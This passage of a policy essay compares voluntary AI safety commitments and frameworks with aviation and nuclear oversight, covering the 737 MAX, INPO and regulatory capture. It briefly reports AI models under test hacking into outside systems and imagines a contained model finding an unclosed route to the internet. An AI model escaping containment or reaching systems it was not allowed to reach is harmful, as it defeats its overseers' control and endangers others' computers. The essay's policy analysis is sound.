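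Whatever the reason, the withdrawals make future audits harder to interpret. Suppose a platform has accepted 100 measures and carries out 60. If it drops 31 of the 40 it was ignoring, its compliance rate rises from 60 to 87 per cent, although nothing has changed for its users. An auditor's report should therefore list the company's past commitments as well as its current ones.

### The 2023 White House commitments

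In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limits. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

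The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed 76 per cent of the time. They would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time by chance, so the scores depended a good deal on judgement. The whole team settled the disagreements.

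The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence and just one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Companies have good reason to protect their weights and to keep quiet about how they do it, so the 17 per cent may mostly reflect secrecy. High scores can also be misleading. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92 per cent, but half the companies made no such models and largely passed by default.

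Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with government, because they had signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. This is modest evidence that a working relationship with officials can turn a general promise into a specific agreement. But the companies might equally have signed the agreements without the promise.

### Safety frameworks and their revisions

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Twelve companies did so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

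Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The standard is very demanding, and no young industry would be likely to meet it. A more useful comparison is with a framework that combined the best provision any of the twelve companies had already written on each criterion. That framework would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

The grades assess only the documents, so a company could score well and ignore its framework, or do careful work that it never describes. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped the Abu Dhabi company G42, which came third, write its framework. They disclose SaferAI's role and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its place.

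Companies also rewrite their frameworks, and the new version may promise less. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that could be found, and any explanations the companies had published for their changes. Seven companies had issued more than one version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions, tracked 710 commitments and additions across them, and asked whether a reader would learn of each important change from the company's explanation.

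Companies had published explanations for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 important changes. The explanations omitted 30 per cent of these changes and described another 34 per cent only vaguely, for example by naming the subject but not whether the rule had become stricter or looser. The other four pairs were revisions by xAI, which published no explanation for any of them.

Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Their explanations failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. About three in four important changes to existing commitments weakened them. That figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all changes.

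The coding has a serious limitation. Claude, an Anthropic model, did the first round, including on Anthropic's own framework, and other Claude models helped check it. Zhu, who had designed the coding rules, settled the disputed cases, and nobody else coded the documents by hand. Agreement in the checks was good on which commitments had changed but weaker on whether a company had announced a change. The results were not especially favorable to Anthropic, though. Its explanation of the third version of its framework failed to identify 58 of 86 changes clearly.

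### Broken, weakened and untestable promises

People who say that AI companies don't keep their promises may mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| What happened | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The company broke a promise | xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results | A clear promise and a public act that contradicts it |
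| The company weakened a promise | Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its danger thresholds | Both versions of the text |
| The promise was too vague to test | In 2023, companies undertook to "empower" their trust and safety teams | None would settle it until someone defines the term |

Clear breaches are fairly rare in these studies. The largest group is six developers, including Mistral and Zhipu, that promised in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so when Stelling and colleagues finished their assessment. Vague promises may explain why there are not more breaches. If a framework commits a company only to "consider" pausing development, nobody can show that the company failed to consider it.

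When a company weakens a commitment in a new version of its framework, the change can be harder to spot than a broken promise. Google DeepMind's framework treated a model as dangerous if it could speed up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version compared the speed-up with "historical rates" and gave no figure, though Google DeepMind described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement. In its early framework, OpenAI promised to continue giving governments and outside researchers access. The next version had only a discretionary clause on outside testing, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned that the promise had been removed.

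Weakening a commitment can be reasonable. Developers wrote the first frameworks before they knew which tests would work, and Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments that its rivals had not matched. But Stelling and colleagues also found several companies that measure risk relative to what competitors have released. If each company relaxes its rules because the others have, the industry's standards can fall without any company breaking a commitment.

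### The White House Accord of September 2026

The most recent set of promises came after several incidents in which models under test got into outside computer systems. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company should have:

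- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from getting into other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

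The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
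| Publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and review whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The companies write the controls themselves. They have also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and the published terms do not require any official to approve the result. Industry therefore has a larger role in the accord than in Australia's codes, where a regulator can refuse a draft, or in the EU's GPAI Code, which independent experts drafted. The government has a say through the task force, whose chairman, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, will run a working group on the accord with the national cyber director, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the task force discussed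 no new rules at its first official meeting in October.

Each company also chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not say who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could certify controls it helped to design, or accept terms so narrow that it never examines the main danger. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open. The December dates do not settle them, since a company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and there is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

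Executives may ignore the internal teams. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee could help if the teams can report to it directly rather than through executives whose product is behind schedule.

The deadlines would be more informative if the companies published their minimum standards, so that outsiders could compare the six and notice later changes, along with the auditor's terms and main findings. The task force is well placed to ask for both. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February, about two weeks after the standards are due.

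### What penalties and monitoring add

Responsible Care and the early disinformation code had neither penalties nor reliable checks, and both did poorly on most measures. That pattern supports King and Lenox, but it cannot show whether the lack of penalties or the lack of checks mattered more. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Most had little authority over products, and they made more progress when they could present a change as necessary to comply with regulation. This suggests that a law with penalties can give such staff more influence even if the regulator never fines the company. But concerns unrelated to compliance or product quality received less attention.

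Penalties can also backfire when the company controls the text. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A developer can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less, much as platforms shortened their lists before the disinformation code became subject to audits. So far there is no sign in the frameworks that the law has had this effect. Weakenings made up 78 per cent of the changes to existing commitments in the pairs of versions completed before the law took effect, and 72 per cent in those completed afterwards. With only three pairs before and five after, the comparison could easily miss a real effect.

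The risk is much smaller if the company cannot rewrite the rule alone. A provider that dislikes a registered Australian code must still follow it, and eSafety has already enforced one against services that had no evident part in writing it. For frameworks, lawmakers could set a minimum that every company must meet and leave the rest to the company. Zhu proposes the more modest step of requiring developers to list each important change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California calls for a justification when a framework changes, and the EU code calls for a list of changes, but a company can satisfy either with general statements. The EU's AI Office already receives each new version from signatories within five business days, so it could compare the versions itself.

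### How selection can mislead

Comparing companies that sign a code with companies that don't can mislead, because the two groups differed before anyone signed. Suppose ten careful companies would each score 70 on a safety measure, ten careless ones would each score 40, and signing has no effect on the scores. If eight of the careful companies and two of the careless ones sign, signatories will average 64 and the others 46, an 18-point gap that could be mistaken for an effect of the code.

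The White House scores show a similar pattern, with companies that signed in July 2023 averaging 69 per cent and those that signed in September averaging about 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection's score supports this view, because it also signed in July but scored only 37 per cent, so signing early evidently did not guarantee a high score. The other six July signatories were all large developers that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, by the time of the scoring. They had more staff to write the public documents that the study rewarded.

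Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. Responsible Care attracted heavy polluters, so anyone who simply compared members' emissions with those of other companies would have blamed the programme for pollution that came before it. King and Lenox reduced the problem by measuring improvement instead, but companies that expected trouble cutting their emissions might have been especially keen to join.

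Their study was possible only because non-members had to report emissions too. No similar requirement exists yet for frontier AI. The task force plans a system through which developers would report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. If it also covered companies outside the accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon, researchers could compare how each company's record changed after September 2026. They would still have to account for differences in how thoroughly and honestly companies report, because a company that looks hard for incidents and reports them all will appear to have more incidents than a company that does neither.

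## Cooperative oversight when failures are rare and severe

Counting incidents helps a regulator only if incidents happen fairly often. A chatbot that produces sexual material for children may do so thousands of times, and a parent or an official with a test account can see it. But a model might help someone build a biological weapon only once, and the warning signs might exist only in the developer's own tests and logs. Aviation and nuclear power have long dealt with rare disasters whose causes are hard to see from outside. American regulators work closely with companies in both industries, with quite different results.

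### How much a clean record proves

Suppose officials hold 200 test conversations with each of two chatbots. One produces forbidden material in 1 per cent of conversations and the other in 5 per cent. The officials can expect about 2 failures from the better chatbot and 10 from the worse one, so they will rarely confuse the two.

Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year under careful oversight and a 5 per cent chance under lax oversight. The probability of ten years without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, under careful oversight and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, under lax oversight. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of oversight equally likely should, after ten years without a disaster, put the chance that oversight is careful at 0.90/(0.90 + 0.60), or only 60 per cent. A lax regulator can therefore have a good record for a long time.

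A regulator can measure most content harms by sampling, but catastrophes from frontier AI would be too rare to sample. This distinction is not absolute. Grooming is hard to sample because it happens in private messages, and a death linked to a companion chatbot is both rare and severe. Frontier models have also caused many small incidents.

### How the FAA delegates certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can use it. It has too few engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that a large manufacturer runs a unit of its own staff who decide whether designs meet FAA rules. The company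 pays them, but in this work they are supposed to represent the FAA, which remains responsible for the final approval.

The FAA meant these delegated staff to handle well-understood, low-risk designs so its own engineers could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety. In practice it delegated much more. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The Columbian, citing a timeline by the transport department's inspector general, reports that the FAA had delegated all 91 by March 2017, the month it approved the aircraft.

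The FAA did not check the delegated work very well either. In 2015 the inspector general found that FAA inspectors often picked up minor faults such as paperwork errors instead of problems that could disable a critical system. In February 2017, unions representing FAA engineers objected to a plan to check designs less at the start and audit them more afterwards. They thought inspectors were unlikely to find an unsafe feature at that later stage. The plan took effect only after the MAX was approved, so it can't explain what went wrong, but the unions were right that it is dangerous to rely on a company to find its own mistakes.

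### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first approved in 1967. Its larger engines changed the way it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 a false reading set it off on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total deaths to 346.

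The House committee investigated what Boeing's delegated staff had known.

| Date of the event | What at least one of the delegated staff knew |
|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic"; federal guidance assumes a response within 4 seconds |
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training |
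| 2016 | A delegated employee worried about false sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly |
| 2017 and 2018 | Boeing delivered aircraft on which a warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work |

The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Some had no duty under the rules to pass on such information.

The FAA also failed to share information among its own staff. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speed and, within hours, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. According to Courthouse News, the inspector general found that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew about the change, but the certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training did not. The FAA did not have a complete account of how MCAS worked until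 January 2019, after the Lion Air crash.

An internal Boeing survey from November 2016, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, suggests one reason delegated staff might keep quiet. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39 per cent reported "undue pressure", and 80 per cent of those (about 31 per cent of all respondents) had experienced it more than once. Some 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97 per cent understood how to report it, but people can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. The survey does not show how often pressure led anyone to approve a bad design.

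The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, called the outcome regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Two of their leading members said in a statement published by AJOT that the FAA had followed its certification process and relied on assumptions it now needed to re-examine. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) agreed in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process. But it also found that the FAA had not completely understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give the delegated staff enough independence.

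Under the test for capture set out earlier, the MCAS case is better evidence that the FAA depended on Boeing's information than that it deferred to Boeing, because officials could not knowingly give way on a danger they had not understood. Deference is easier to see in two other disputes, over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. Engineers can disagree in good faith, but if the specialists were right, those decisions departed from the FAA's mandate in Boeing's favour.

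Boeing's influence over the FAA continued after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times. The tests took place while the FAA was deciding, under intense public attention, whether to let the MAX fly again.

### The 2020 law and the return of delegation

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but changed the terms. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit, and it cannot delegate work on certain critical features until it has checked the assumptions behind them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and managers who interfere with delegated staff can face fines.

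The new rules did not remove every source of pressure. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere, but managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the Democrats who had led the House investigation, complained that the FAA was reluctant to consider enforcement action over the MAX against Boeing or the individuals responsible.

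In 2025 and 2026 the FAA gave Boeing back a different power, that of issuing airworthiness certificates. Every aircraft needs its own certificate before delivery, separate from the approval of its design, as Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* explains. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue them for all MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing's and the FAA's inspectors had been reaching similar findings.

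Taking turns is a clever way to check delegated staff because the regulator does the same job and can compare the results. But Boeing knew about the comparison and had good reason to be careful while it lasted. Final checks are also much better at finding a badly fitted part than a mistaken design assumption, the kind of error that caused the MAX crashes.

The FAA seems to be doing more of the work of approving designs itself. When it approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the MAX, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other critical areas. The inspector general still has doubts about the agency's oversight. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports a new audit, which cites a panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines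 MAX in flight in January 2024. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 also remain open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft designs, as Boeing did when it added MCAS to the MAX.

### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation point to aviation's safety record. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in the whole period. Aviation authorities around the world delegate because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than any official could. In 2016, one of Boeing's delegated staff worried about the combination of false sensor data and repeated activation that later brought down both aircraft. An outside inspector might never have thought of it. On this view, delegated staff found the problem and the reporting rules were at fault. Congress treated the matter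 in roughly this way.

The point about expertise is stronger than the point about the safety record. American airlines owe their safety to pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers as well as to certification, and many of the aircraft they flew in those years were older designs. The record also leaves out both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines operated the planes. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head cited a record of one fatality in 90 million flights to foreign regulators. The House committee thought this record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

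### The nuclear industry's inspection body

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. Operators there had made the same mistake and then corrected it, but nobody passed an effective warning to Three Mile Island.

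In December 1979 the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, inspect plants and spread lessons from accidents and near misses. Many of its early staff came from the navy, which had run submarine reactors under strict discipline since the 1950s.

About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. Experienced staff on loan from other companies watch operators and compare their work with good practice elsewhere. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but discusses them with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly faces colleagues who know that an accident there would damage them too. The ratings also affect what a company pays the industry's mutual insurer, which requires its members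 to belong to INPO.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) is the best-known account of why this worked. After Three Mile Island, every operator's future depended on how the worst one performed, because another serious accident might have led the public to demand the closure of all the plants. Rees argues that this shared danger turned separate companies into a community with its own professional standards, in which shame was a strong motive. INPO could not compel anyone, but according to Rees, companies knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, could intervene if peer pressure failed.

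The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC worked together. INPO warned the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, about poor management for years without much success. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing assessment of Philadelphia Electric's management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure helped to change the leadership, but only after the NRC had shut the plant.

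Critics object that Rees relied heavily on people inside the industry, and that it is hard to separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC, which also became stricter after 1979. Plants certainly improved, and unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. But critics also point out that operators had a financial reason to reduce shutdowns, because a stopped reactor earns nothing.

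Secrecy is another problem, because people who live near a plant cannot find out how its own industry rates it. A public interest group spent years trying to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. INPO's defenders say that operators would be less frank if their admissions became public, and they may be right.

The third objection is that both bodies can miss the same danger. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO, on its visits, nor the NRC's inspectors had found the damage. The previous autumn, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December to look for cracks in the lid, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's own inspector general concluded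 that the agency had done so largely to spare the company financial harm. That decision comes closer to meeting the test for capture than anything in the MCAS case.

The absence of another meltdown since 1979 is limited evidence that American reactors became safer. They have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since then. If meltdowns happened at an average rate of 3 per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one every 14 years with about 94 reactors, the chance of seeing none in 4,000 reactor-years would be about 5 per cent. A rate that high is therefore unlikely but possible. Trends in shutdowns and other less serious events are better evidence of improved safety.

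### What separated the two industries

Five differences may explain why cooperation worked better in nuclear power.

| Condition | American nuclear power after 1979 | The 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | An accident at one plant threatened every operator | The crashes mainly hurt Boeing, and its rival Airbus could gain |
| Visible near misses | INPO collected reports of lesser failures and circulated the lessons | A Lion Air crew overcame the same fault the day before the crash, but the captain did not record the switches that had solved it |
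| Independent technical skill | INPO had its own experts, and the NRC stationed inspectors at every plant | The FAA relied on Boeing's assessments and did not fully understand MCAS |
| Credible penalty | The NRC could shut a plant, and poor ratings raised insurance costs | Fines were tiny beside profits, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after the second crash |
| Commercial pressure | Most operators had regional monopolies and could share methods | Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model |

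This list is inferred from two cases whose outcomes were already known, so it cannot show which condition mattered most. The conditions also reduce the danger without removing it, as Davis-Besse shows.

### How frontier developers compare

Frontier developers share a reputation to some extent. The White House accord followed incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but companies that had reported no such incident also signed it. A failure at one developer can therefore bring new obligations for its rivals. But customers can also switch to a competitor, as airlines could switch to Airbus. Developers outside the accord, such as Zhipu, face none of its peer pressure. INPO creates pressure by letting chief executives see the findings about each other's companies, but nothing in the accord's published terms would let them see an auditor's findings in this way.

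Developers have had many near misses, but nobody outside OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach until the company reported it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found that AI companies had not yet agreed on norms for transparency, and recommended a system for reporting harm after release. Such a system would probably work much better for hacking than for biological weapons, because a break-in leaves traces on someone else's machines. If an amateur gets useful advice on a pathogen and then gives up, the only trace may be a conversation in the developer's records.

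Governments have some independent technical skill, but it is thinly spread. Britain's AI Security Institute replayed its July incident and published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The FAA could not scrutinize MCAS in this way before the first crash. But the institute depends on voluntary access, and the EU's AI Office has a small safety staff. Neither has anything like the NRC's permanent inspectors at each plant. Their officials could end up like the FAA's, checking paperwork because they lack the time or knowledge to check the system itself.

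Penalties look stronger on paper than those Boeing faced. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of FAA cases, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement. Even the full amount was less than 0.05 per cent of its gross profit over roughly the previous five years. More recently, Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reported another small penalty, and Ryan's *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (2026) reported that the payment had gone undisclosed for months. A fine that small does little to deter a large company, especially when it goes undisclosed.

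The European Commission can now fine model providers and restrict access to their models, but it has done neither yet. Boeing's experience suggests that restrictions would matter more than fines. After the panel blew off in 2024, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and by mid-2026 it had raised the limit only to 47. A limit like that costs a manufacturer money every month until the regulator is satisfied. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent would probably be a delay to its next model.

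Frontier developers resemble Boeing most in the commercial pressure they face. Managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. Southwest Airlines, an important customer, wanted an aircraft that its pilots could fly without new simulator training, which gave Boeing a strong reason to play down MCAS. Developers are in a similar race, and several of their safety frameworks already measure risk relative to what competitors have released.

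Competition also makes it harder to copy INPO. In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that the oil industry create a similar body, but noted that oil companies guard their technology from one another, which electricity companies had not needed to do. A frontier developer would be just as unwilling to let a rival's engineers spend two weeks watching how it trains and tests a model. An inspection body with its own permanent staff could avoid part of that problem, though it would lose the current experience that visiting peers bring.

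### Why a content regulator's relationships might help

Since disasters are too rare to show which companies are trustworthy, a regulator has to judge companies by how they handle smaller matters. Content regulators have many examples to draw on. Ofcom knows that Snap's first assessment seemed to understate the risks, and eSafety knows which companies answered its notices fully and which made the fixes they promised. A new agency for frontier AI would start with no such history and might take several years to build one.

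Several AI companies already deal with content regulators, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which has the same owner as X. They employ people who know how to answer a legal notice or document a risk assessment, and the regulators know how to write questions that are hard to evade. OpenAI and Anthropic have less contact with these regulators because they do not run large social networks, but Australia's chatbot rules already bring companies that offer general assistants into contact with eSafety.

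Known contacts can also save time in an emergency. If OpenAI had spoken to a regulator every week, its warning about the Medicare breach would probably have reached senior officials much sooner than it did through an address for public tip-offs. This is an inference. Even a good contact would not have helped during the weeks when OpenAI was unaware of the breach.

INPO offers some support for the idea that habits can move between institutions. Its early staff brought the navy's methods to civilian plants, and Rees thinks this contributed a good deal to INPO's success. But they were moving between reactors, where the physics and many of the dangers were the same. A content regulator's staff would be moving between problems with much less in common.

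### Why they might mislead

A content regulator's contacts inside a company may be the wrong people to ask about severe risks, because they mostly work in trust and safety, while other teams train the models, test them for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. A trusted contact could honestly tell the regulator that all is well because nobody has told them about a worrying test. Even within the FAA, news of the MCAS redesign did not pass between the flight test staff and the certification engineers, though both worked for the same small part of government.

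Familiarity can also lead a regulator to mistake something new for a small change. In 2013, Boeing planned to present MCAS as part of a system the FAA already knew, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". The plan was plausible partly because the FAA had been approving versions of the 737 for half a century. A regulator that has spent years on chatbots could similarly treat an AI agent as a chatbot with extra features, when the main danger is what it can do to other people's computers. The EU's code already makes exceptions for models similar to ones developers have shown are safe, so developers have a reason to describe new models as similar.

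A company's past honesty with a regulator may not predict its honesty when it has more to gain from concealment. A platform that is candid about hate speech gives up fairly little. The same company might gain far more by hiding a test result that would delay its most important model. The larger the gain, the higher the chance of detection must be to keep the company honest.

Perhaps the most serious worry is the habit of compromise. Content regulators routinely negotiate, usually for good reasons. If a platform agrees to half of what a regulator wanted on age checks, some children are safer, and the regulator can measure the result and ask for more next year. But if a developer agrees to close nine of the ten routes by which a model under test could reach the internet, a model that searches for a way out may use the tenth.

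The FAA compromised when it accepted that fitting the MAX with a modern crew alerting system would be impractical and too expensive. The House committee thought such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes. Partial measures can still lower the chance of an accident. But a regulator who concedes too much on a rare danger will usually see no bad result for years, and may take this as evidence that the compromise was sound.

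These arguments rest largely on analogy, because there is hardly any direct evidence on how content regulators handle severe AI risks. The European Commission is the closest test case. It enforces both the Digital Services Act, which covers large platforms, and the AI Act's rules on frontier models, so it deals with Google, Meta and Microsoft under both. But it has been able to enforce the rules on models only since August 2026, and different groups of officials do much of the work under each law. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents, but the companies had already admitted those failures, so these cases do not yet show whether officials who know a company well are better at finding failures it has not admitted.

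## Safeguards against capture and their costs

Many safeguards against capture also make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, give three examples. A government can limit officials' discretion, rotate them among the companies they oversee, or have one agency regulate several industries so that no single industry dominates it. These measures interrupt the long-term relationships that trust depends on.

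The case for having one agency cover several industries supports giving frontier oversight to an existing regulator with a broad remit, like Ofcom. But Google and Meta are among the largest companies in both online safety and AI, which weakens this safeguard.

The legal scholar Reiss (2012) suggests finding out when close relations serve the public instead of trading accusations of capture. Good evidence from other industries supports some safeguards, while others rest mostly on theory.

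### A public interest group at the table

Tripartism gives a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with companies, and the same right as the regulator to take a company to court. If the regulator overlooks a breach, the group can pursue it, so a company gains less by winning over officials. The group also brings facts and opinions from outside the industry, which should help counter information capture and cultural capture.

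Ayres and Braithwaite argued that some capture is desirable. They used the word broadly, to include a regulator that lets a company off, and judged each case by its combined effect on the company and the public. Suppose a regulator overlooks a breach. If the company saves 10 and the public loses 2, society gains 8, so strict enforcement would be wasteful. If the company saves 2 and the public loses 10, the leniency is harmful. If the gain and the loss are equal, leniency only moves money from the public to the company. They reached the same conclusion about capture using a theory of democracy that values citizens' power over decisions affecting them.

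This argument is persuasive for minor rules. An AI Office official who ignores a late form while a developer's safety team finishes an urgent test probably benefits the public. The argument is much less persuasive for severe risks, because nobody can estimate the public's loss with confidence, and the company may have influenced the judgement of the official making the estimate.

A company could also win over the public interest group. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the role contestable, so that a rival group could replace one that had become too lenient. Elected safety representatives in Australian workplaces come fairly close to this. In Victoria, they have been able to issue formal improvement notices to employers since 1985, and their colleagues can vote them out. Frontier AI has no such electorate, because almost anyone could be at risk.

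*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite, in their proposals, underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence. AI policy offers some support for this. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, urged the US Senate to have government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. A consumer group and a group that fears human extinction would probably still want a regulator to spend its time on different things. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. The institute has criticized AI companies harshly, so the connection has not obviously softened its position, but a rule on conflicts of interest would have to deal with such cases.

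Tripartism could also reduce the information the regulator receives. A developer may tell officials about a test in which its model gave useful advice on a pathogen, but would be reluctant to tell a campaign group. Some of the details would also be dangerous if they leaked. Admitting only one vetted group, with a duty of confidentiality, would reduce the danger, but the group's supporters could not then check what it had agreed to.

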